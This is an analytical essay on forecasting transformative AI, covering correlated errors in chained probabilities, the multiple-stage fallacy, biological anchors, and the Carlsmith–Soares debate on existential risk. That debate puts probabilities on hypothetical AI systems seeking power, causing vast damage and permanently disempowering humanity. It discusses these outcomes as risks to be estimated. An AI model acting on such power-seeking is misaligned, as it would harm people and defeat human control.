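AI forecasts often leave out this kind of reaction on purpose. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, assuming no large catastrophe, no major supply-chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo et al., 2026) assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's group had previously been unclear about this, because its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for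 slowdowns while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed none would happen.

Anyone who uses such a forecast as the first step of Karnofsky's chain has to account for the possibility of a slowdown. If a forecast gives a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2100 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance that a slowdown would delay it past 2100, the first estimate should be about 68%. The 25% has to be estimated for a world where AI is advancing quickly, since that is when people are most likely to demand a slowdown. The possibility of this delay should reduce only the first estimate, because reducing the second as well would count it twice.

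### Errors with a common cause

Independent errors partly cancel, so three log errors with a typical size of 0.3 produce a total of only about 0.52. When errors depend on each other, the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, has an extra term for each pair of steps:

Var(log P) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃

Here σ is the typical size of the log error in a step, and ρ is the correlation between two errors, which runs from −1 to 1. The quantity ρσσ is the covariance of the pair. If every σ is 0.3 and every pair has the same correlation, the formula reduces to 0.27 + 0.54ρ:

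| Correlation between errors | Typical total log error | Range around Karnofsky's 16.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 10% to 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 8% to 35% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 7% to 41% |

Karnofsky chose all three probabilities himself, so his temperament is an obvious shared cause of error in them. There is some evidence that a forecaster's general outlook affects several answers at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI benchmarks than those who expected it later. Epoch AI pointed out that the two forecasts don't have to go together, because someone could expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly but consider them weak evidence that human-level AI is close.

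The growth of computing power could have the same effect. It influences both when companies can afford to train transformative AI and how many copies they can run afterward. If chip production stalled, a forecaster who had extrapolated the old trend would probably have overestimated both the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100 and the chance that it soon displaces humans.

A mistaken view of intelligence could affect all three steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks intelligence is mostly one general ability that grows as developers build larger systems. She will expect AI that can do research to also be good at running companies and governments, and at designing institutions that last. If intelligence is really a collection of separate skills, each requiring its own data and experience to learn, she will have been too confident about every step.

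Some shared causes make errors cancel. One forecaster might set a low bar for transformative AI, give it an 80% chance by 2100, and give such AI a 42% chance of displacing humans. Another might set a high bar and give 50% and 67%. Both get about a third for the first sense of the claim, so if they disagree only about where to set the bar, the disagreement doesn't affect the result. But multiplying one forecaster's first number by the other's second gives about 54% or 21%, depending on whose first number is used.

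Shared errors can also change the average final probability. In the earlier example, the correct figure for each step could be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times Karnofsky's estimate. The errors were independent, and the average stayed at 16.7%. If the same factor always applies to all three steps instead, the final probability is 2%, 17% or 56%, which averages 25%.

The increase happens for the same reason as in the two-world example: the arrival of transformative AI would be evidence that the later chances are on the high side too. It applies only if Karnofsky left that evidence out of his later estimates. If his 50% is already the right figure for worlds in which transformative AI arrives, the average stays at 16.7% and the shared errors only widen the range.

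### How forecasting models handle correlated inputs

Lifland and Jurkovic built correlation into part of their forecast. They listed the gaps between AI that does well on a benchmark of research tasks and a superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. They estimated how many months of progress each gap would take to close and added the months together. They drew the estimates with a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too.

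They did not publish a version without the correlation, but its effect can be calculated for their six gaps other than time horizon. If those gaps were independent, the chance of all six being shorter than their median estimates would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.7, it is about 22%. The chance that all six are longer than their medians rises by the same amount, so both very early and very late dates become more likely. The average total does not change, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are correlated.

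METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, instead draws each input independently in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The date in the title is the median for AI that automates 99% of AI research and development. It depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a larger share of the work. METR tests each input separately and concludes that both of these would have to be unfavourable for the date to fall after 2036.

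Given that conclusion, the probability of late dates depends heavily on the assumption that the inputs are independent. If each input had a 10% chance of being unfavourable enough, independence would imply a 1% chance that both were. If they had the same cause, the chance could be as high as 10%. One possible shared cause is that real research is harder to improve than current measurements suggest, which would make software gains harder to find and reduce how much of the work each gain automated.

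### How much evidence overlapping sources provide

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky summarises the evidence for his 2/3 estimate in a six-row table. He treats the probabilities in only two rows as direct forecasts of transformative AI. A survey of AI researchers implies a 50% chance by 2060, and the biological anchors method gives 50% by 2055. The other four rows address how much proof such a claim should need. They cover whether any given century is likely to be the most important, what the length and scale of past AI research imply, whether economic history rules out explosive growth, and whether earlier AI forecasts were too optimistic.

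The two forecasts are only five years apart, but the rows overlap, so together they make a less broad case than they seem to. Karnofsky says that many of the underlying reports came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time. These include *Bio Anchors*, on the biological anchors method, and *Brain Computation*, which *Bio Anchors* draws on. The two reports in the row on economic growth also overlap, since *Explosive Growth* reuses much of the analysis in *Human Trajectory*.

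A standard formula estimates how much such overlap matters. If n sources are equally reliable and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. For five sources with a correlation of 0.6, that is 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in general, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

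| Correlation between sources | Independent sources that five are worth | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

How much sources depend on one another can decide whether a claim looks likely. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees five sources that would each double the odds on their own. If the sources are independent, they multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 78%. If they are worth only 1.5 independent sources, they multiply the odds by about 2.8 and raise the probability to 24%.

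Nobody has measured the correlation between Karnofsky's sources, so the 0.6 is only an illustration. The six rows also cover different questions, which the formula does not account for. The survey probably depends least on Open Philanthropy's own reasoning, since its answers came from AI researchers. But Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers had not thought very hard about the question, and a minority who were asked a slightly different version gave much later dates.

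Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to check several of the reports. For example, machine learning researchers reviewed *Bio Anchors*, and economists reviewed *Explosive Growth*. Such reviewers are good at finding mistakes within a report, but they are less likely to correct a bias in the organisation's choice of questions, because each reviewer sees only one part of the case.

A reader can learn more from overlapping sources if she can tell what they share. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine the opinions of experts who rely on some of the same information. Suppose two experts each base an estimate on ten observations, six of which they have in common. Together they have seen 14 different observations. Someone who averages their estimates gives the six shared observations double weight, and her answer is only as precise as one based on 12.5 observations.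 If she can identify the shared observations and count each one once, her answer is as precise as one based on all 14. A reader of *Bio Anchors* and *Brain Computation* can do something similar by checking which conclusions depend on the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

Karnofsky agrees with critics that the discussion of these topics is too "small, homogeneous and insular", but he does not think people should wait for a mature field of experts before acting. He publicises the hypothesis partly because more attention might bring out good rebuttals. The formula supports seeking criticism from outside the group. With a correlation of 0.6, a sixth source from the same circle would add only 0.03 to the effective number of sources, while an unconnected source would add 1.

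The same problem affects newer forecasts. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates in three ways when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The first method extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, the second extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third extrapolates AI companies' revenue. He was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently". This made him somewhat more confident.

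But Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same underlying model of how quickly AI improves. He set his inputs before seeing the results, but the group acknowledges that its members' existing views may still have biased them subconsciously. If the three methods had a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth about 1.4 independent ones. METR's simpler model also gives broadly similar results, which METR takes as a sign that the group's conclusions do not depend on the complicated details of its model. That inference is reasonable, but the similar results are weaker evidence about the date, because METR based its model on the group's and took many of its inputs from existing forecasts.

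## Whether splitting a question into many steps biases the answer

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people may tend to estimate those probabilities too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the website Arbital that they usually do. He described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a probability that sounds reasonable, multiplies them together and gets a small answer. He objected that anyone can do this to almost any event, including events that later happened.

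If this is right, Karnofsky's 17% for the second sense of the claim could be too low simply because he reached it in three steps. Sceptics who use six or ten steps would be even further off.

### Four ways to get an answer that is too low

Yudkowsky's best-known example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, an August 2015 article in which the American statistician Nate Silver estimated Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver divided the race into six stages, from the crowded early campaign, through the first state contests, to the final fight for delegates. He gave Trump an even chance at each stage, for an overall chance of 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

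One result cannot refute Silver's estimate of 2%, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty. The case against the estimate depends on how he reached it.

Someone asked in August 2015 whether Trump can win the final fight for delegates will probably picture Trump as he was that August. But to multiply the probabilities of the stages correctly, they need his chance of winning that fight given that he has already survived months of scrutiny and done well in the early states. If the stages share a cause, such as his real strength as a candidate, picturing him as he was in August makes the product too low.

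A forecaster can estimate the probability of each stage given success at the earlier ones and still update too little on those successes. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of clearing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of clearing each. His chance of clearing the first stage is then 50%. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so the correct probabilities for the six stages are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Their product is 11%, seven times Silver's figure. A forecaster who raises her later estimates by only half as much as she should gets less than 5%.

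People also avoid giving probabilities close to 100% because doing so sounds overconfident. If an outcome with a probability of 80% requires ten equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of 97.8%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% for a step can give the outcome at most 60%, and one who never goes above 90% can give it at most 35%.

Finally, the product is only the chance that the event happens by the listed route. A chain that required Trump to win the Iowa caucuses would have missed what happened, because he lost there and still won the nomination. If the listed steps have a joint probability p, and the event has a probability r when at least one of them fails, its total probability is p + (1 − p) × r. With p and r both at 5%, the total is 9.75%, so including the other routes nearly doubles the answer even though they are unlikely to succeed. With p at 33%, as in Karnofsky's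 minimum for the first sense, the same r only raises the total to 36%. Neglected routes therefore matter most when a chain gives a very small answer.

### When multiplying is right and adding is wrong

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the report that contains the six-step argument Bates used for his survey. He accepts that it is hard to imagine updating on earlier premises, that extra premises tend to lower the answer, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. But he points out that some events do require many things to happen, and that an argument with very few premises can hide this.

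His later example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Splitting that prediction into parts and multiplying their probabilities is the right way to estimate how likely it is. A detailed forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years may be a milder case. Carlsmith thinks arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", meaning the number of separate things that have to be true, and that a good breakdown shows that number without adding to it.

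He also suggests that when one factor drives several steps, it should become its own step. In the Trump example, that step would be whether Trump was a strong candidate, which has a 20% chance of being true. A strong candidate clears all six stages 53% of the time, which gives 10.6%, and the small chance that a weak candidate gets through brings the total back to 11%. The forecaster then has to think hard about only one uncertain fact and no longer has to imagine being surprised five times in a row.

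Calling an estimate an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy" therefore doesn't show that it is wrong. A critic still has to identify a conditional probability that is too low or a route to the outcome that the estimate leaves out.

The reverse error is to list many routes to an outcome and add up their probabilities. The rule for two events is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and people easily forget the subtraction. Ten routes with a 10% chance each add up to 100%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. If all ten depend on the same circumstances, that chance could be as low as 10%.

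The habit of avoiding extreme numbers pushes the answer down when every step must happen and up when any one step would be enough. Nate Soares shows this in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. If people give roughly even odds to each of n steps that must all happen, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. If any one of the n steps would be enough, it tends towards 1 minus that figure. With six steps, even odds give 1.6% in the first case and 98.4% in the second.

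The reverse error is harder to catch because people rarely write out the sum. Someone who argues that an outcome is likely because "there are so many ways it could happen" usually hasn't assigned a probability to any of them.

Someone with no view on any of the three steps might give each one even odds and get 12.5%, which is close to Karnofsky's 16.7%. His figures could still be right, and his "at least" partly allows for the problem. But the 16.7% adds little to his judgement that none of the steps is very likely or very unlikely.

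### Experiments on compound events

Psychologists have tested how well people judge combinations of events without doing the arithmetic. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. In the simple bet, half the marbles were red and a player won by drawing a red one, a 50% chance. In another, 90% of the marbles were red and a player won by drawing red seven times in a row, putting each marble back after drawing it. The chance of that is 0.9⁷, or 48%, but most people preferred it to the simple bet. In a third bet, 10% of the marbles were red and a player won by drawing at least one red in seven draws, again putting each marble back. The chance of that is 52%, but most people preferred the simple bet.

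People in Bar-Hillel's experiment overestimated the chance of an event that needed seven successes in a row and underestimated the chance of one that needed at least one success in seven tries. They seem to have started from the chance of a single draw and adjusted too little. This supports splitting a chain into steps and multiplying, since doing so corrected unaided guesses that were too high. However, Bar-Hillel told people the exact chance of each draw. A forecaster who has to guess those chances can multiply correctly and still get the wrong answer.

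Adding detail can make a story seem more likely even though each detail is one more thing that could fail to happen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

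An invasion of Poland gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, and they judged the invasion and the break together more than three times as likely as the break alone. Karnofsky also tells a connected story in his series, in which AI automates research, research speeds up, digital people appear and civilization spreads through the galaxy. A reader who judges the whole story by its coherence could easily give it a higher probability than the product of the probabilities of its steps.

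Other experiments show why a list of routes can mislead. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) used fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They asked people what share of a car's failures to start belongs on each branch, such as the battery, the fuel system or the ignition. With the full diagram, people put 7.8% under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without three of the branches, to which the first group had assigned a total of about 39%. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

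About five-sixths of the missing probability went unnoticed. An author who lists the steps of one route to an outcome is likely to underestimate the probability of the unlisted routes in the same way. A small correction for "anything I've left out" may therefore be too small, even when an expert makes it.

Breaking up a category can also raise people's estimates. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73% for the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler called splitting a category this way "unpacking". Naming a possibility reminds people of it and makes it seem more probable.

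In his second step, Karnofsky unpacks a category by asking whether digital people, misaligned AI or something else will replace humans as the main force in the world. If the list inflated his estimate by the same factor as in the students' answers, his 50% would be about 40% without it, and his minimum for the first sense would fall from 33% to 26%. Nobody has measured the effect for a question like his, but it may have biased his estimate upwards, whereas critics of long chains would expect his argument to be biased low.

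### Whether splitting a question improves forecasts

Some methods of splitting up a forecast make it more accurate. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people forecast a series of figures, such as monthly sales. Edmundson (1990) built a program that guided forecasters to identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before making a prediction. Forecasts made with it were significantly better than unaided ones and about as good as those from statistical methods. But a forecaster can check a seasonal pattern against many past years. Transformative AI will arrive only once, so the steps in a forecast of its arrival can't be checked against earlier cases in the same way.

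*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on one-off events. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain forecast whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. Each person first gave a direct probability for each event, then estimated how likely success would have to be for the decision maker to act and how likely success actually was. Finally, they could revise their direct forecast.

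The researchers combined the two intermediate answers using four different formulas and compared the results with the direct forecasts. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Three of the formulas beat the direct forecasts. The fourth, which did worse, treated the decision maker as perfectly predictable, giving 100% if success was more likely than the threshold and 0% if it was less likely.

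The other three could have succeeded even if the participants learned nothing by splitting the question. One of the formulas can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, whatever the participant answers. This keeps people who know little from being confidently wrong, and Gomez and colleagues found that the formulas tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25. The study also covered only three events, so its 96 participants provided far fewer than 96 independent tests.

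The experiment gives better evidence that splitting a question exposes inconsistency. Nearly 64% of participants gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with their intermediate answers. For example, a participant might think an action unlikely but put its chance of success above the level required. Around 30% of participants changed their direct forecasts after the exercise, and the changed forecasts improved by an average of 0.05 on the Brier score. The steps may therefore be more useful for making forecasters reconsider their first answers than for calculating replacements.

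The experiment did not test a long chain in which every step must happen. Its results are also consistent with both sides of the argument over Yudkowsky's fallacy, because the same intermediate answers produced better or worse forecasts depending on how the researchers combined them.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for the same Open Philanthropy contest that Bates entered. Their milestone is stricter than Karnofsky's transformative AI. It requires AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work with robots, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. Karnofsky's PASTA would need to automate only science and technology.

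| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
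| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that theirs is fair because its steps assume little about the algorithms and so cover most routes. Their one strong assumption about the route, which they defend at length, is that such an AI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips.

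They also respond to the criticism that they used unconditional probabilities. They assume that in a world on track for transformative AGI, companies will build chip factories and power plants far faster than they do today. Without that assumption, their estimates for chips and costs would be much lower. But they think some risks would also be higher in that world, because governments would have more reason to regulate, and a country that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might start a war. Careful conditioning therefore lowers some of their estimates, an effect readers would not expect from Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy.

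This is a good reply to the accusation that they forgot to condition, but they may still have conditioned too little. The steps for running costs and chip production both depend on how much computing an AGI needs. If it needs little, it will be cheap to run and the world will not need many new chip factories. Learning that the cost had fallen below $25 an hour should therefore considerably raise the estimate for the production step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their 46% already takes the earlier steps into account, so the disagreement is about how much higher it should be.

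The final probability in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" depends largely on its estimate of how much computing an AGI will need. The paper puts the brain's computing at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and gives an 80% chance that an AGI will need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that, in either direction. Carlsmith's 2020 report on the same question concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, which is at least 100,000 times less than the paper's figure for the brain and lies outside its 80% range. If Carlsmith's figure is right and this raises the probabilities of the cost and production steps to 90% each, that one change raises the final probability from 0.4% to 4.4%.

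The learning step may not always be necessary either. An AGI that learned a job as slowly as a person does could still master it by 2043 if its algorithms were ready by 2028. It would need to learn faster only if the algorithms arrived late or it had to learn many jobs one after another.

A mild bias on every step would have an even larger effect. If each correct figure were halfway between the published one and 100%, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the product would be 12%. That is thirty times higher and within the contest judges' range of roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the inputs needed for a result above 10% unreasonably high, and they may be right, particularly about the cost step. But a reader could reach such a result by thinking they were somewhat too doubtful throughout, without rejecting any one step outright.

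Little of the list could be checked by October 2026. About a sixth of the period had passed, and no war, pandemic or depression had derailed AI development. If those three risks were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first sixth without such an event would raise the final probability only from 0.40% to about 0.44%. The increase should be even smaller if, as the essay assumes, the danger of war grows as AGI gets closer.

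The algorithm step is harder to check because no one can confirm that an algorithm is sufficient until a system built on it does the work. The 60% estimate may be too low, given that METR's 2026 model has a median of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. But that is another forecast, and it doesn't cover robots or the cost of replacing most human workers.

The essay is also weak evidence against Karnofsky's first step, even for a reader who accepts all ten numbers. Karnofsky allows until 2100 and uses a less demanding standard, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect much higher probabilities after 2043.

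### Carlsmith's six premises and Soares's reply

Carlsmith estimates the chance that humans permanently lose power to AI by 2070 and that this is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. He assigns each of six premises a probability conditional on the earlier ones, then multiplies these to get about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%.

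Soares thinks that Carlsmith's 5% is far too low. In the table, the last column divides up the gap between their answers on a log scale, so that the shares add up to the whole gap:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 10% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 9% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 31% |
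| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 15% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% | 33% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 2% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 100% |

Nearly two-thirds of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from two premises, about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether a serious failure would grow into a complete loss of control. Disagreement about whether the technology will arrive by 2070 accounts for only a tenth. If both were certain that it would, Carlsmith's other figures would imply an 8% chance of catastrophe and Soares's an 81% chance.

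On safety, Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to remove most of an AI's tendency to seek power by training against it, and that tests would reveal many of the remaining problems before deployment. He adds that companies would have reasons not to release a system they didn't trust. Soares replies that the problem would be fatal if it took longer to solve than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, even if it weren't extraordinarily hard. He expects people under pressure to deploy systems despite obvious warning signs.

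In discussing whether a failure would spread, Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of ending human control. He expects governments to react strongly to such a disaster. Soares doubts that one will happen, because an AI able to do that much harm would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also doubts that governments would learn from it, because the world did not ban risky research on viruses even after the $10 trillion warning of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked large reactions.

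These disagreements are about AI and politics, and they would remain even if neither man had multiplied probabilities. But Soares also thinks the multi-step format lowered Carlsmith's answer. He points out that even odds on each of six premises give about 1.5%, even odds on each of three give 12.5%, and 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this bias with a shorter version of the argument in an appendix to his report. He gives 65% that the technology arrives, 35% that the safe version is much harder to build, and 20% that the unsafe systems then cause a catastrophe. These multiply to about 5%, as in the six-premise version. Even odds on all three would have given 12.5%, so he was not just choosing numbers near 50%. The check is weak, though, because he was already used to the six-premise version and deliberately kept the two consistent.

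Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that his quick answers for six premises would give a lower result, and they gave 69%. Splitting the question lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, a factor of 1.1, whereas his six-premise estimate is 13 times Carlsmith's. This suggests that most of their disagreement is not about the number of steps, though it doesn't show how much splitting affects someone with less extreme views. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since Soares used a broader idea of dangerous AI than Carlsmith's.

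Carlsmith also restated his argument as the chance that things go well, and got 95%. As Soares points out, this only rewrites the same calculation, because any one failed premise is enough for safety. Soares's own test is to write survival as a chain of conditions too. For example, someone might think that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the safety problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Soares gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, as an illustration and not as his own view, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%.

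Together with Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe, that leaves 72.5% of the probability in neither chain. At least one list must contain a condition that isn't necessary, and it would be useful to find out what happens in the worlds that neither describes. Carlsmith begins his reply with those worlds, saying that people could survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or that a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem.

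Eli Lifland raises a similar concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe could come about, rather than how humanity would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks this choice may have led Carlsmith and his reviewers to underestimate the risk.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith defends keeping his premises separate. He thinks that whether AI arrives, whether it is hard to make safe, and whether people will fail to make it safe are different questions, and that reasonable people can be uncertain about each for different reasons. He sees no obvious physical connection between how hard AI is to make safe and how soon it arrives. He also does not think that most of the danger comes from routes outside his premises, and in the report he adds only a percentage point or two for them.

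He takes the possibility of a common cause more seriously. Possible causes he lists include very rapid AI progress, general incompetence in how societies respond, and Yudkowsky being right about most of this. He also told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because worlds with $1 trillion of damage may be more closely linked to worlds with a total loss of control than he had assumed.

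Even a small chance that Soares is right can raise the estimated risk substantially. Suppose a reader gives his three-premise view a 10% chance of being correct and otherwise accepts Carlsmith's numbers. Her probability of catastrophe if the technology arrives is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 8%, or about 16%. Multiplying by Carlsmith's 65% chance that the technology arrives gives 10.5%, twice his original answer. She should make this correction only if Carlsmith didn't already account for the possibility that people like Soares are right when he chose his figures.

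Small changes across the premises would also double Carlsmith's answer. It would pass 10% if he raised his first five estimates from 65% to 75%, 80% to 92%, 40% to 46%, 65% to 75%, and 40% to 46%. Few people could tell by introspection which set of estimates they believed.

Carlsmith reports that low and high values for all the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he had earlier put the low end at 0.1%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He says the numbers are useful mainly for helping people find out where they disagree.

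## How far the arrival date of transformative AI moves with its inputs

Karnofsky's first estimate, a 2/3 chance of transformative AI by 2100, draws on forecasts made between 2016 and 2021. The most detailed of them now seems to put its arrival about twenty years too late. An error that large is serious for anyone planning for 2030, but it may barely change the 2/3 estimate, because the arrival date can shift by decades and still fall before 2100.

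### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, wrote the biological anchors report in 2020. In his summary on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls it the forecast he finds most informative. Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computing, measured in arithmetic operations, to train a single AI model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

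Nobody knows how many operations such a model needs, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing it took to "train" one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises her six answers, which assume the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Central estimate of operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
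| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. "Horizon" means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It ranges from one second to about 30 years, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

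She then estimated what developers could afford. She expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years and the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

The forecast for any year is the chance that a developer can afford the computation required, averaged over the anchors by weight. A developer who can afford 3 × 10³⁴ operations has probably passed the three lowest anchors, which have a combined weight of 30%, and has an even chance of having passed the medium-horizon anchor, which adds 15%, for a total of about 45%. Cotra's full calculation gave 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The forecast could never exceed 90%, however cheap computing became, because she had set aside 10%.

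### From an error in computing to an error in years

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer has C today, needs R, and effective compute grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is log(R/C) ÷ log(g). If R is wrong by a factor of k, the date is wrong by log(k) ÷ log(g) years. A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore costs more years when growth is slow:

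| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if the requirement is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|
| 15-fold (computing 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold) | 2.5 years |
| 10.7-fold | 2.9 years |
| 3.6-fold | 5.4 years |
| 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) | 6 years |
| 1.7-fold (Cotra's trends once spending reaches its limit) | about 12 years |

Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. With 10.7-fold growth a year, a developer would cross that range in less than 13 years.

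Critics mostly attacked the anchors. The evolution anchor is easy to criticize because it counts nearly every ancestor as a nematode worm, but the high and low anchors largely cancel. The weighted average of the six exponents is 34.8, close to the medium-horizon anchor's 34.5. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast. Alexander also helped write the *AI 2027* scenario.

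The growth rate of training computation mattered much more than the estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires. An error in the requirement adds or removes part of the distance, whereas an error in the growth rate changes how long the entire distance takes. The largest AI of 2020 had used about 10²³ operations, roughly 12 orders of magnitude short of the average anchor. Covering that distance takes 22 years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected the 3.6-fold rate, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold.

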